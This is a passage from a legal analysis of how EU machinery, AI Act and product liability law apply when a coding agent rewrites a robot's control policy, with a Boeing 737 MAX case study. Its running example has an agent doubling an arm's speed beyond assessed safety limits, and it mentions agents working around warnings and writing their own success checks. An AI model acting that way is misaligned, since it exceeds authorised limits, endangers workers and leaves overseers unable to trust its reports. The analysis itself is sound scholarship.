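The testing company Intertek argues in *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) that frozen networks count. Its reasoning is that training makes a network's behaviour hard to predict, and freezing the network doesn't change this. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would gain business if this reading prevailed. Recital 54 does give this reading some support, since a frozen network is just as opaque as one that is still learning.

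The wording of the law favours the narrower reading. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, the second property would add nothing to the first. Annex III also requires manufacturers to assess hazards that might arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests that the evolution happens after the sale. The Regulation as adopted refers to autonomy and self-learning instead of "AI", as Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, and a frozen network no longer learns.

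Recital 55 doesn't quite settle the matter, though, because it exempts software that people programmed to perform certain functions, and nobody programmed a network's responses one by one. The Commission's guide to the Regulation may eventually clarify this, but it will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors of the Commission's guide had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions by October 2026. A company that wants a frozen network to perform a safety function has the better argument that it doesn't need a notified body, but it would be prudent to budget for one.

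The table applies these rules to the three forms of agent-authored policy when the policy is part of a machine that Annex I doesn't list for some other reason.

| Form of policy | Notified body if the policy has no safety function | Notified body if the policy ensures a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Not needed | Not needed, unless the code relies on a learned component |
| Fixed trained network | Not needed | Disputed |
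| Code that an agent writes while the robot works | Not needed | Very probably needed |

The packing cell's control policy belongs in the middle column whichever form it takes. A humanoid's learned balance controller belongs in the right-hand column, because the robot can't stop safely without it. Code like RHO's, which calls neural networks to recognise objects, also belongs there if the plant uses it to recognise people and stop the arm. In the bottom row, machine learning changes the robot's behaviour during use, even though the language model's own weights stay fixed while it writes.

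A policy must meet Annex III even if no notified body has to assess it. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its control system must not make it act outside its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A system like ACAP, whose agents write programs during the task, would therefore need a reliable boundary around its arms even if the agents had no safety function.

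A harder case is an agent that retrains a network every night and freezes it before the morning shift. Each version is fixed while the robot runs, but the machine behaves differently from week to week. If the manufacturer supplies the agent as part of the machine, the two together look at least partially self-evolving. If the plant connects its own agent later, each new version looks more like a modification of a finished machine.

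### What makes a modification substantial

Most modifications don't turn anyone into a manufacturer. Under Article 3, a modification is substantial only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine now needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

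Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine, or for the affected part of a larger assembly. The plant would have to assess the risks, compile the documentation and declare on its "sole responsibility" that the cell complies. Recital 26 requires a new conformity assessment before the modified machine goes into service, but the plant need not repeat tests on equipment the change doesn't affect. If the cell was built under the old directive, the plant would have to declare that it meets the new Regulation, including requirements that didn't exist when the integrator designed the cell.

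Article 18 applies to a "natural or legal person", so the agent can't be the manufacturer. In the packing cell, the manufacturer would most likely be the company that employs the supervisor. If an outside supplier's agent changed the policy without anyone at the plant merging it, the text would be unclear about which company carried out the modification. Private owners are exempt, so someone who lets a coding agent speed up their own robot for personal use does not become its manufacturer.

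The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers under Article 17 if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, whether or not the change requires new guards. A dealer who had an AI agent tune a robot before delivery could easily meet this condition.

### Whether doubling the arm's speed is substantial

The packing cell meets the first and third conditions. The agent changed the software of a machine already in service, and the faster arm may hit someone before it can stop.

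Whether the manufacturer foresaw the change depends on the documentation. Under Recital 32, the risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine or puts it into service. If the integrator wrote that the plant may change the policy freely up to an enforced limit of 0.5 metres per second, it foresaw a nightly edit within that limit, but not one that raises the speed to 1.0 metres per second.

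An integrator might write that an agent may change anything, so that the plant could say every change was foreseen. The integrator would then have to assess the risks of everything the agent might do, including running the arm at top speed. Otherwise, its own declaration would be unsound.

If the integrator sent out the faster policy itself, the change would be planned by definition, and the integrator would still be the manufacturer. It would have to keep its declaration up to date and correct any machine it has reason to believe doesn't comply.

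Assuming nobody foresaw the change, the answer depends on the fourth condition, namely what the plant needs to run safely at the new speed.

| What the cell needs at 1.0 m/s | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A wider detection zone on the existing scanner | Probably not, because nobody adds a guard or device |
| A second scanner, connected to the safety controller | Yes |
| A fence with a gate that stops the arm when it opens | Yes |
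| A fixed fence without switches | Probably not, because the safety control system stays the same |
| A stronger mounting for the arm | Yes, if the arm would otherwise be unstable or too weak |

The case in the last row could realistically happen. Swinging an arm along the same curve at twice the speed takes four times the centripetal force, and the arm's mounting has to withstand the reaction.

In the original example, the scanner can probably cover the extra half a metre that the faster arm requires, so the plant only has to change a setting. On a literal reading, that doesn't make it the manufacturer. Euronorm's plain-language guide, *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, also describes the condition as additional guards or safety devices that require changes to the safety circuit. Recital 26 is looser, and calls a modification substantial when "new significant protective measures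 are required". Someone could argue that nearly doubling the detection distance is significant. But recitals help interpret an article and cannot replace its wording, so the literal reading is the safer prediction.

Oddly, two plants could merge the same edit and expose their workers to the same danger, but only the one with the shorter-range scanner would have to sign a declaration. The definition also refers to "a modification" and doesn't mention adding up gradual changes. An agent that increased the speed by 2% a night would double it in 35 nights, though perhaps no single step would require a new guard. A careful plant would compare each new version with the machine the manufacturer originally declared, rather than with the previous night's version.

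Even if the plant isn't the manufacturer, the integrator may have broken the law when it designed the cell. Annex III requires control systems that prevent machines and operators from changing settings in dangerous ways. It defines operators to include people who adjust a machine, which arguably covers the supervisor who clicked "merge", and it makes no exception for people with permission. If the arm's safe speed was only a number in a file that the agent could edit, a cell first put into service after 20 January 2027 would arguably have failed this requirement from its first day. The plant also has duties as an employer, because the Regulation lets member states set rules to protect workers who use machines.

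If the safety controller enforces the assessed limits on speed, load and space, most of these questions don't arise. The integrator can foresee every policy that stays within those limits, and the agent's edits don't increase the risk beyond what the integrator has already declared acceptable.

### The logs a machine must keep

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III also requires records of software changes. The control system must be able to log interventions and the versions of "safety software" uploaded after the machine is sold or first used, and it must keep each entry for five years after the upload. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour, it must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. Both kinds of record are kept only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies.

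The five-year log might contain nothing useful about the packing cell, because nobody uploaded new safety software that night. If the integrator hadn't classed the control policy as safety software, an inspector could find no sign of a problem in the log even though the cell had become dangerous.

Section 1.1.9 partly fills this gap by requiring the machine to collect evidence of any modification of its installed software or configuration, legitimate or not. The machine should therefore have recorded that the policy changed, though the section doesn't specify how long to keep the evidence. Neither section expressly requires a record of who or what wrote the new version, which tests it passed or who accepted it. The plant's Git history might contain all of this, but the Regulation doesn't require the plant to keep a Git history.

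Manufacturers have had little time to prepare for these rules. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that many position papers called for a delay so the rules would match a separate cybersecurity law. In April 2026, the Commission foresaw no delay and aimed to have EN 50742, a harmonised standard on protection against corruption, ready before January 2027. The expert group approved a first chapter of guidance on the logs and related requirements only on 5 November 2026.

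The Commission was also reviewing about 670 existing standards to see which requirements of the new law they cover. It planned to restrict their effect where necessary, for instance on AI safety. An integrator who follows ISO 10218 can't assume that the standard covers every new requirement on learning systems.

### The July 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. Its Annex I sorts product laws into two sections. For products under Section A, these duties apply directly, in addition to the product's own law. For products under Section B, only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and the product's own law has to supply the rest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026.

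In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until new standards exist, a manufacturer whose high-risk AI complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards may presume that the AI meets the corresponding requirements in Annex III, under a provision reprinted in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

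Industry groups had campaigned for the move. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, welcomes the end of "double conformity assessment" under two laws in *AI omnibus* (2026). It estimates that this will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year, a figure based on a 2025 report by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute.

Two overlapping sets of documents would certainly have cost money, but the double assessment was less of a threat than it sounds. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had already concluded that a notified body for machinery could also check the AI Act's requirements without full designation under that Act. The AI Act also let companies add its risk and quality management duties to the systems they already had.

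In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record of the cause. It objects that machinery has lost clear, binding rules on AI in exchange for a promise, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry those rules over. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

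The unions are right about the uncertainty, but keeping machinery in Section A would not have made the AI Act's duties apply any earlier, because the amendment that moved it to Section B also postponed the duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation offers more than the article suggests, including limits on self-evolving machines and the one-year record of safety decisions. However, it has no specific rules on the quality of training data and gives the forklift driver no right to see the record. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk body, takes a middle view. The stated aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, and whether this works will depend on what the Commission writes.

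The confederation also fears a narrower definition of "safety component". Under the amended AI Act, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems used only for purposes such as automation or "performance optimisation". Emergency braking on a forklift should still qualify, since its purpose is to prevent collisions. A system that steers the forklift and also avoids people would be easier to describe as automation, and the provider determines the intended purpose. However, the definition still also covers components whose failure endangers people.

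Under this part of the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. The dispute over frozen networks therefore also affects which machines the 2028 requirements will cover. If a frozen person detector is not self-evolving, and nothing else about the machine requires a notified body, the new requirements will not apply to it. They won't apply to the packing cell's control policy either, no matter how often an agent rewrites it.

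## The Boeing 737 MAX: a control law changed after its safety assessment

Most robot makers in the EU declare their own machines safe, but an airliner in the United States needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it carries passengers. The Boeing 737 MAX received its certificate in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor sent it false readings. A year before certification, Boeing had allowed this software to move the tail about four times as far, and some of the safety documents were never updated to reflect the change.

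People wrote and tuned the software without a coding agent, but the case is closely relevant to agent-tuned policies because investigators could trace a changed setting through each stage of its approval. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after obtaining an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

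### How one sensor could push the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings stall and lose lift. FAA rules require an airliner to handle smoothly at high angles of attack, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a control law in the flight control computer that turned sensor readings into movements. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

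The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Angle-of-attack sensors are on the outside of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. A Bloomberg analysis that the House committee cites found at least 140 cases of damage to these sensors on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

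On the Indonesian flight, Lion Air 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without a response from the pilot.

Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had less power to push the nose down. Tanker pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick, whereas 737 MAX pilots had to recognise the problem and carry out a separate procedure.

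### The first assessment and the larger limit

In November 2012, Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded to a runaway stabiliser. One pilot, helped by a colleague, dealt with it in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether the design should allow for pilots who didn't recognise the failure quickly enough.

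Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. The figure follows FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no studies supporting these times. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots.

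Boeing rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", according to Indonesia's official accident report as quoted by AirInsight, an aviation site. That rating required neither a second sensor nor the more rigorous analysis that a higher rating would have required. Outside normal flight, Boeing rated the same malfunction "hazardous", which limited its probability to 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the system's failure probability by a 10⁻³ probability that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ met the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a misuse of the 10⁻³ figure, which it believed was meant for choosing flight tests.

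In March 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the effect of the new limit depended on how soon the pilot responded.

| Pilot responds after | Movement under the old limit | Movement under the new limit |
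|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Under the old limit, MCAS stopped by itself after about 2.2 seconds, so a slow pilot faced no more movement in one activation than a quick one. The new limit made the four-second assumption much more important. Boeing's internal documents on MCAS repeated the ten-second result in almost the same words from 2015 to 2018, before and after the limit changed.

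### What Boeing reassessed and what it passed on

Senior managers approved the larger limit on 30 March 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update the certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension to low speeds, and did not consistently update the hazard assessment. One required test of handling with the stabiliser out of position was based on the stabiliser moving for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, although a failure could move it at MCAS's faster rate.

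Boeing's simulator tests also left out the other effects of a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the pilots faced a shaking control column and conflicting warnings while MCAS pushed the nose down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had not evaluated how this combination might affect pilots' responses.

Engineers at Boeing did raise most of the dangers in time, as emails and records in the House committee's report show.

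| Date | What engineers asked or noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Some pilots may respond too slowly | Boeing kept the four-second assumption |
| December 2015 | MCAS may be vulnerable to a single faulty sensor | MCAS went into service using one sensor at a time |
| 15 June 2016 | What does MCAS do if the sensor is faulty? | A colleague replied, wrongly, that it shuts down immediately |
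| June 2016 | MCAS counteracted a test pilot's adjustments | A meeting chose an "easy fix" and no additional flight tests |

Pilots learned even less about MCAS, because the FAA let Boeing remove it from the crew manual. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, made the request a few hours after managers approved the redesign, writing that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

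### Approval by Boeing's own staff

Like most aviation authorities, the FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whom the House committee cites.

The FAA initially retained approval of two important safety analyses covering MCAS. In December 2016, it accepted the stabiliser analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017, it rejected the flight control computer analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

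The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. These employees were expected to try to settle questions within Boeing's organisation before involving the FAA's experts.

One of these employees had agreed in 2013 to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system. According to the minutes, emphasising its novelty might bring "greater certification and training impact". At least four of these employees later prepared, approved or received documents recording the ten-second result, and the House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

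Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, described it as new, and disclosed its larger operating range, and that FAA staff observed the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS's existence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that separate groups within the FAA received the information in fragments, which made its importance hard to see. The reviewers believe more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though they do not object to delegation itself.

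Boeing's own chief project engineer for the 737 MAX, Michael Teal, told committee staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow response could be catastrophic. No engineers reported directly to him. He was in much the same position as the chief engineer in NSPE's Case 86-2, who sealed plans he hadn't checked in detail.

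### What carries over to an agent-tuned policy

Like the packing cell's change of speed, raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees undermined an assumption recorded elsewhere. The assumption concerned how quickly a pilot would respond in Boeing's case, and how far the arm travels before it stops in the cell's.

Boeing also had a good reason to make the change, since the aircraft handled badly near a stall. An agent has a good reason to raise a robot's gripping force if the robot keeps dropping boxes, and the test results may well improve. Boeing made one such change and spent almost a year certifying the result, whereas an agent may make several in a night. A plant that relies on people to notice which changes matter is therefore likely to miss an important one sooner than Boeing did.

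Boeing had the slow pilot's result in writing for six years before the first crash, so better records alone would not have prevented the crashes. An agent's log might likewise contain a failed trial or a warning that the agent then worked around. Somebody has to read the log, know which safety assumption that entry contradicts, and have the authority to stop the release.

Approval by the maker's own staff is normal for factory robots, and it usually has fewer safeguards than Boeing's did. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, even if pressure weakened it, while the supervisor who merges an agent's change has no such duty to an outside body. If the agent also wrote the success check, as in ENPIRE, the supervisor may have no independent evidence.

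Most factory robots have no licensing regulator, which limits the comparison. The FAA could have withheld the 737 MAX's certificate, and it grounded the plane three days after the second crash, though other countries' authorities had acted sooner. A similar regulator for robots would not be enough, since the FAA had the power to examine MCAS closely and didn't use it. A robot regulator would also need to learn about changes to safety assumptions and have enough engineers to examine them.

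A fixed robot arm also has an advantage over an aircraft, because a separate safety controller can cut the arm's power. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Boeing relied on the pilots to correct MCAS. A humanoid is closer to the aircraft in this respect.

After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, pushes the nose down only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. The last change limits the harm from unforeseen mistakes, as an enforced speed limit does for a robot. As part of the new approval, the FAA used simulators to test how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

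### Who answered for the 346 deaths

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The charge did not depend on whether the design was negligent. In an agreement to defer prosecution, filed the same day, Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families.

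Forkner was the only employee to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the FAA and defrauding airlines, and a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022. Jurors don't give reasons, but the House committee had been unable to establish whether anyone told him about the redesign before he asked to remove MCAS from the manual. Teal and the programme's general manager both thought he should have been told, but neither was certain that anyone had told him. When a company loses track of who knew about a change, it is hard to hold any one person responsible.

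In January 2024, two days before the agreement with Boeing was due to expire, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, as a lawyer for the families recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). That May, the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal.

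In May 2025, the Justice Department chose not to prosecute Boeing after all, and the judge dismissed the case that November. The new agreement required Boeing to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that it also lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, when the company might otherwise have had an independent monitor. That condition is surprisingly lenient, given that the case concerned a company's influence over its own approval.

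The families asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the outcome. On 31 March, the judges ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the department had not violated the families' rights in reaching the 2025 agreement, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The court then refused to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

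The civil courts gave at least some families a clearer answer about who was responsible. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated* (Finn, 2026) reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in Ethiopia, heard Boeing accept full responsibility for that crash in open court. In August 2026, an Illinois federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer killed on the same flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Because Boeing had accepted responsibility, the family could win damages without proving which Boeing employees had made the mistake.

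## The EU Product Liability Directive: an injury caused by an agent-written policy

Under EU law, people injured by a defective product must show that it was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. The UN engineer's family had a similar advantage once Boeing accepted responsibility. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extends this liability without fault to software, including AI systems. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Article 15 prevents companies from using contracts or terms of use to exclude their liability to an injured person.

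The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text applied them only after 9 December, and the old directive covers only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May.

### Which countries have adopted it

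A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Reed Smith, surveyed their progress less than four months before the deadline and listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

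Germany's parliament passed its implementing law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

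Suppose an integrator sells the packing cell in March 2027, in a country that has adopted the directive. In June, the plant's coding agent doubles the arm's speed and the supervisor merges the change. The arm then breaks the wrist of a worker who has gone in to clear a jam. She can claim against any company that counts as the manufacturer of a defective product or component under Articles 4 and 8.

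| Company | What it manufactures |
|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm, which is a component of the cell |
| Integrator | The cell, including the components it built in or approved |
| Plant | Software it develops for its own use, and the whole cell if it substantially modifies it |
| Supplier of the coding agent | The agent, and possibly the control policy |

The robot maker faces little risk of liability if the arm brakes as well as its data sheet promised. The plant's position is less obvious, but if its agent writes a new control policy, the plant appears to be the manufacturer of that policy from the first shift that runs it. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use", and a product that nobody has sold enters service when a business first uses it.

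Januschewsky, who builds software with the coding agent Claude Code, is less concerned about desktop tools kept for personal use, because they never go on the market. This reasoning may not cover a factory, because its own commercial use can be enough for the directive to apply.

In this example, though, the agent only changed one number in a policy the integrator had supplied. Recital 39 exempts businesses that carry out repairs or other work short of a substantial modification. If every edit created a new product, that exemption would have almost no effect for software. A plant whose agent writes an entire policy is more exposed to liability than one whose agent changes a value, but the directive sets no boundary between the two cases.

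The worker may also be unable to sue her own employer, because some countries bar such claims after accidents at work and compensate the worker through insurance. Article 15 forbids national law to exclude liability under the directive, but Recital 11 says the directive does not affect insurance and social security schemes. It is unclear how a court would reconcile these when the employer is also the manufacturer. If an insurer pays her and takes over her rights, it can pursue the integrator under Article 5.

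### Whether the cell was defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The packing cell fails this test at 1.0 metres per second because its scanner may detect a person too late for the arm to stop.

It is harder to decide whether the cell was already defective when the integrator sold it. The worker could argue that a safe cell would not have kept its speed limit in a file that an agent could edit. A court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that customers will connect to the cell, and by 2027 an integrator can expect some customers to connect a coding agent. The court must also consider safety law, and the Machinery Regulation arguably requires protection against dangerous changes to settings.

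The integrator would reply that its handbook gave the speed that the scanner's settings depended on, and that the plant ignored it. This argument is weaker here than in an ordinary negligence case. Under Recital 31, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine. The supervisor's mistake doesn't reduce what the integrator owes the worker either, because Article 13 rules out reductions for the acts of third parties, though the worker's own negligence could reduce it.

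An integrator that supplies its own learning agent as part of the cell would find it even harder to contest liability, because under Recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harmful behaviour.

A manufacturer faces a greater liability risk when many robots run copies of the same frozen policy. Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because another product from the same production series has proved defective. If 200 cells run the same policy and a court finds it defective after it injures someone in one of them, people hurt in the other cells could use that finding. This would be harder if an agent had rewritten the policy differently in every plant.

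### Updates and "manufacturer's control"

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product was sold. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer controls the changes it makes and those it authorises or consents to. Under Recital 18, it does not consent to an added component merely by making the connection technically possible or by failing to forbid the component.

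| How the faster policy reached the arm | Does the integrator control the change? |
|---|---|
| The integrator's agent sent it as an update | Yes |
| Another company's agent sent it with the integrator's approval | Yes |
| The plant's agent wrote it, and the integrator had agreed to such edits | Probably |
| The plant's agent wrote it, and the integrator had only left the file editable | Probably not |

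The last row is less certain if the integrator can send updates to the cell remotely. Article 4 also defines control as the ability to supply updates, and Recital 19 treats a product as remaining under the manufacturer's control for as long as that ability lasts. On a broad reading, the integrator would be liable even for an edit it never saw. But Article 11 requires the faulty software itself to be within the manufacturer's control, and Recital 50 describes such software as something the manufacturer supplied or approved. These provisions support a narrower reading, which is more sensible because the integrator can have remote access without knowing what the plant's agent changed.

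Remote access could still deprive the integrator of its defence in another way. If the integrator learned that customers' agents were raising speeds and didn't send an update to enforce a limit, the worker could blame the injury on the missing update. The integrator would answer that Recital 51 imposes no duty to provide updates and mainly concerns cybersecurity, and a court could accept either argument.

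If an integrator foresees an agent's edits, it can spare the plant from becoming the manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. But if it also consents to those edits, it may become liable for any defect they introduce. Integrators would therefore be wise to consent only to edits within limits that the safety controller enforces.

### When a substantial modification shifts liability

Under Article 8, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service is liable as its manufacturer. The directive takes its test for substantial modification from product safety law, which for the packing cell means the Machinery Regulation. The answer again depends on whether the faster arm needs a second scanner or only a new setting on the existing one. If the plant has to add a scanner, it can avoid liability only for damage that it traces to a part the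 change didn't affect.

Recital 40 dates a software modification to the moment it is actually made, so the plant could become liable overnight, before anyone there has realised that the cell needs a new declaration of conformity.

The Machinery Regulation applies only from 20 January 2027, and the directive it replaces doesn't define substantial modification. Where safety law sets no threshold, the Product Liability Directive treats a change as substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, wasn't foreseen in the manufacturer's risk assessment, and increases the risk. Doubling the arm's speed easily meets that test. Unless national rules set a different threshold, a plant could therefore be liable as the manufacturer of the cell if it merges the edit in late December 2026, but might not be if it merges it in February 2027.

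If the modification isn't substantial, the worker still has a claim against the integrator for the original design, and perhaps one against the plant as the developer of its own software. If both companies are liable, Article 12 lets her recover the full amount from either, and they can divide the cost between themselves. She could also sue the plant for negligence under national law, but would have to prove fault. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, withdrew it in 2025, and faced calls in October 2026 from Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament to revive it.

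A claim generally expires ten years after the product reaches the market or enters service, and only a substantial modification restarts the period. A worker injured in the eleventh year might therefore have no claim against the integrator under the directive, even if an agent wrote the code that caused the injury the night before.

### Disclosure, presumptions and missing records

The worker doesn't know what the agent did or why. Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. That could include the agent's instructions and logs, the Git history, the test results and the record of the merge. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document.

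It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. Recital 42 extends disclosure to new documents that the defendant compiles from existing evidence. The plant might have to explain thousands of lines of an agent's log instead of handing them over in bulk. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes further than its existing rules on documents.

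The worker normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if her injury is typical of that defect, as a blow from an arm that stopped too late would be. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

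Missing records can count against a defendant in several ways, depending on why they are missing.

| State of the records | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The plant has the agent's logs but doesn't disclose them | The court presumes a defect |
| The law required the machine to log certain data, and it had no means of doing so | The court presumes a defect |
| Nobody kept the agent's logs, and no law required it | No automatic presumption, but the plant has less evidence for its defence |
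| Only the agent's supplier has the logs | National law decides whether the worker can get them if the supplier isn't a defendant |

The second row follows from Recital 46, which treats missing logging equipment as a breach of safety requirements. A cell that couldn't record the change of speed, as the Machinery Regulation requires, would therefore be in breach. But that requirement doesn't cover the agent's reasoning and test results, and Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant has. A plant that deletes each agent's session in the morning therefore doesn't automatically face a presumption.

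It would still be taking a considerable risk, because the companies bear the burden of proving their defences. An integrator that blames a later edit has to show which version it delivered, and a plant that blames the integrator's original policy has to show what its own agent changed. Without records, either company may be unable to prove its case.

The court must also presume a defect or the causal link if the worker shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulties, despite disclosure, in proving it because the facts are too technical. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulties and doesn't require her to explain how the AI system works. She would hardly need this rule in the packing cell, where an engineer can measure the stopping distance. It would matter much more if a robot controlled by a neural network had suddenly swung a box at her and no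 one could find the reason in the network's weights. To rebut the presumption, the defendant would need tests relevant to that danger.

The threshold may vary between countries. According to Reed Smith, the drafts in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and it isn't clear that the directive allows this.

### Losses and defences

Only people can claim under the directive. The worker can recover for her wrist injury, for medically recognised psychological harm, and for personal property such as a broken phone, even if she also used it for work. Compensation for pain depends on national law. The plant can't claim for the robot arm, the crushed boxes or the lost production, because Article 6 excludes property used only for work and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. The plant would have to rely on its contracts for those.

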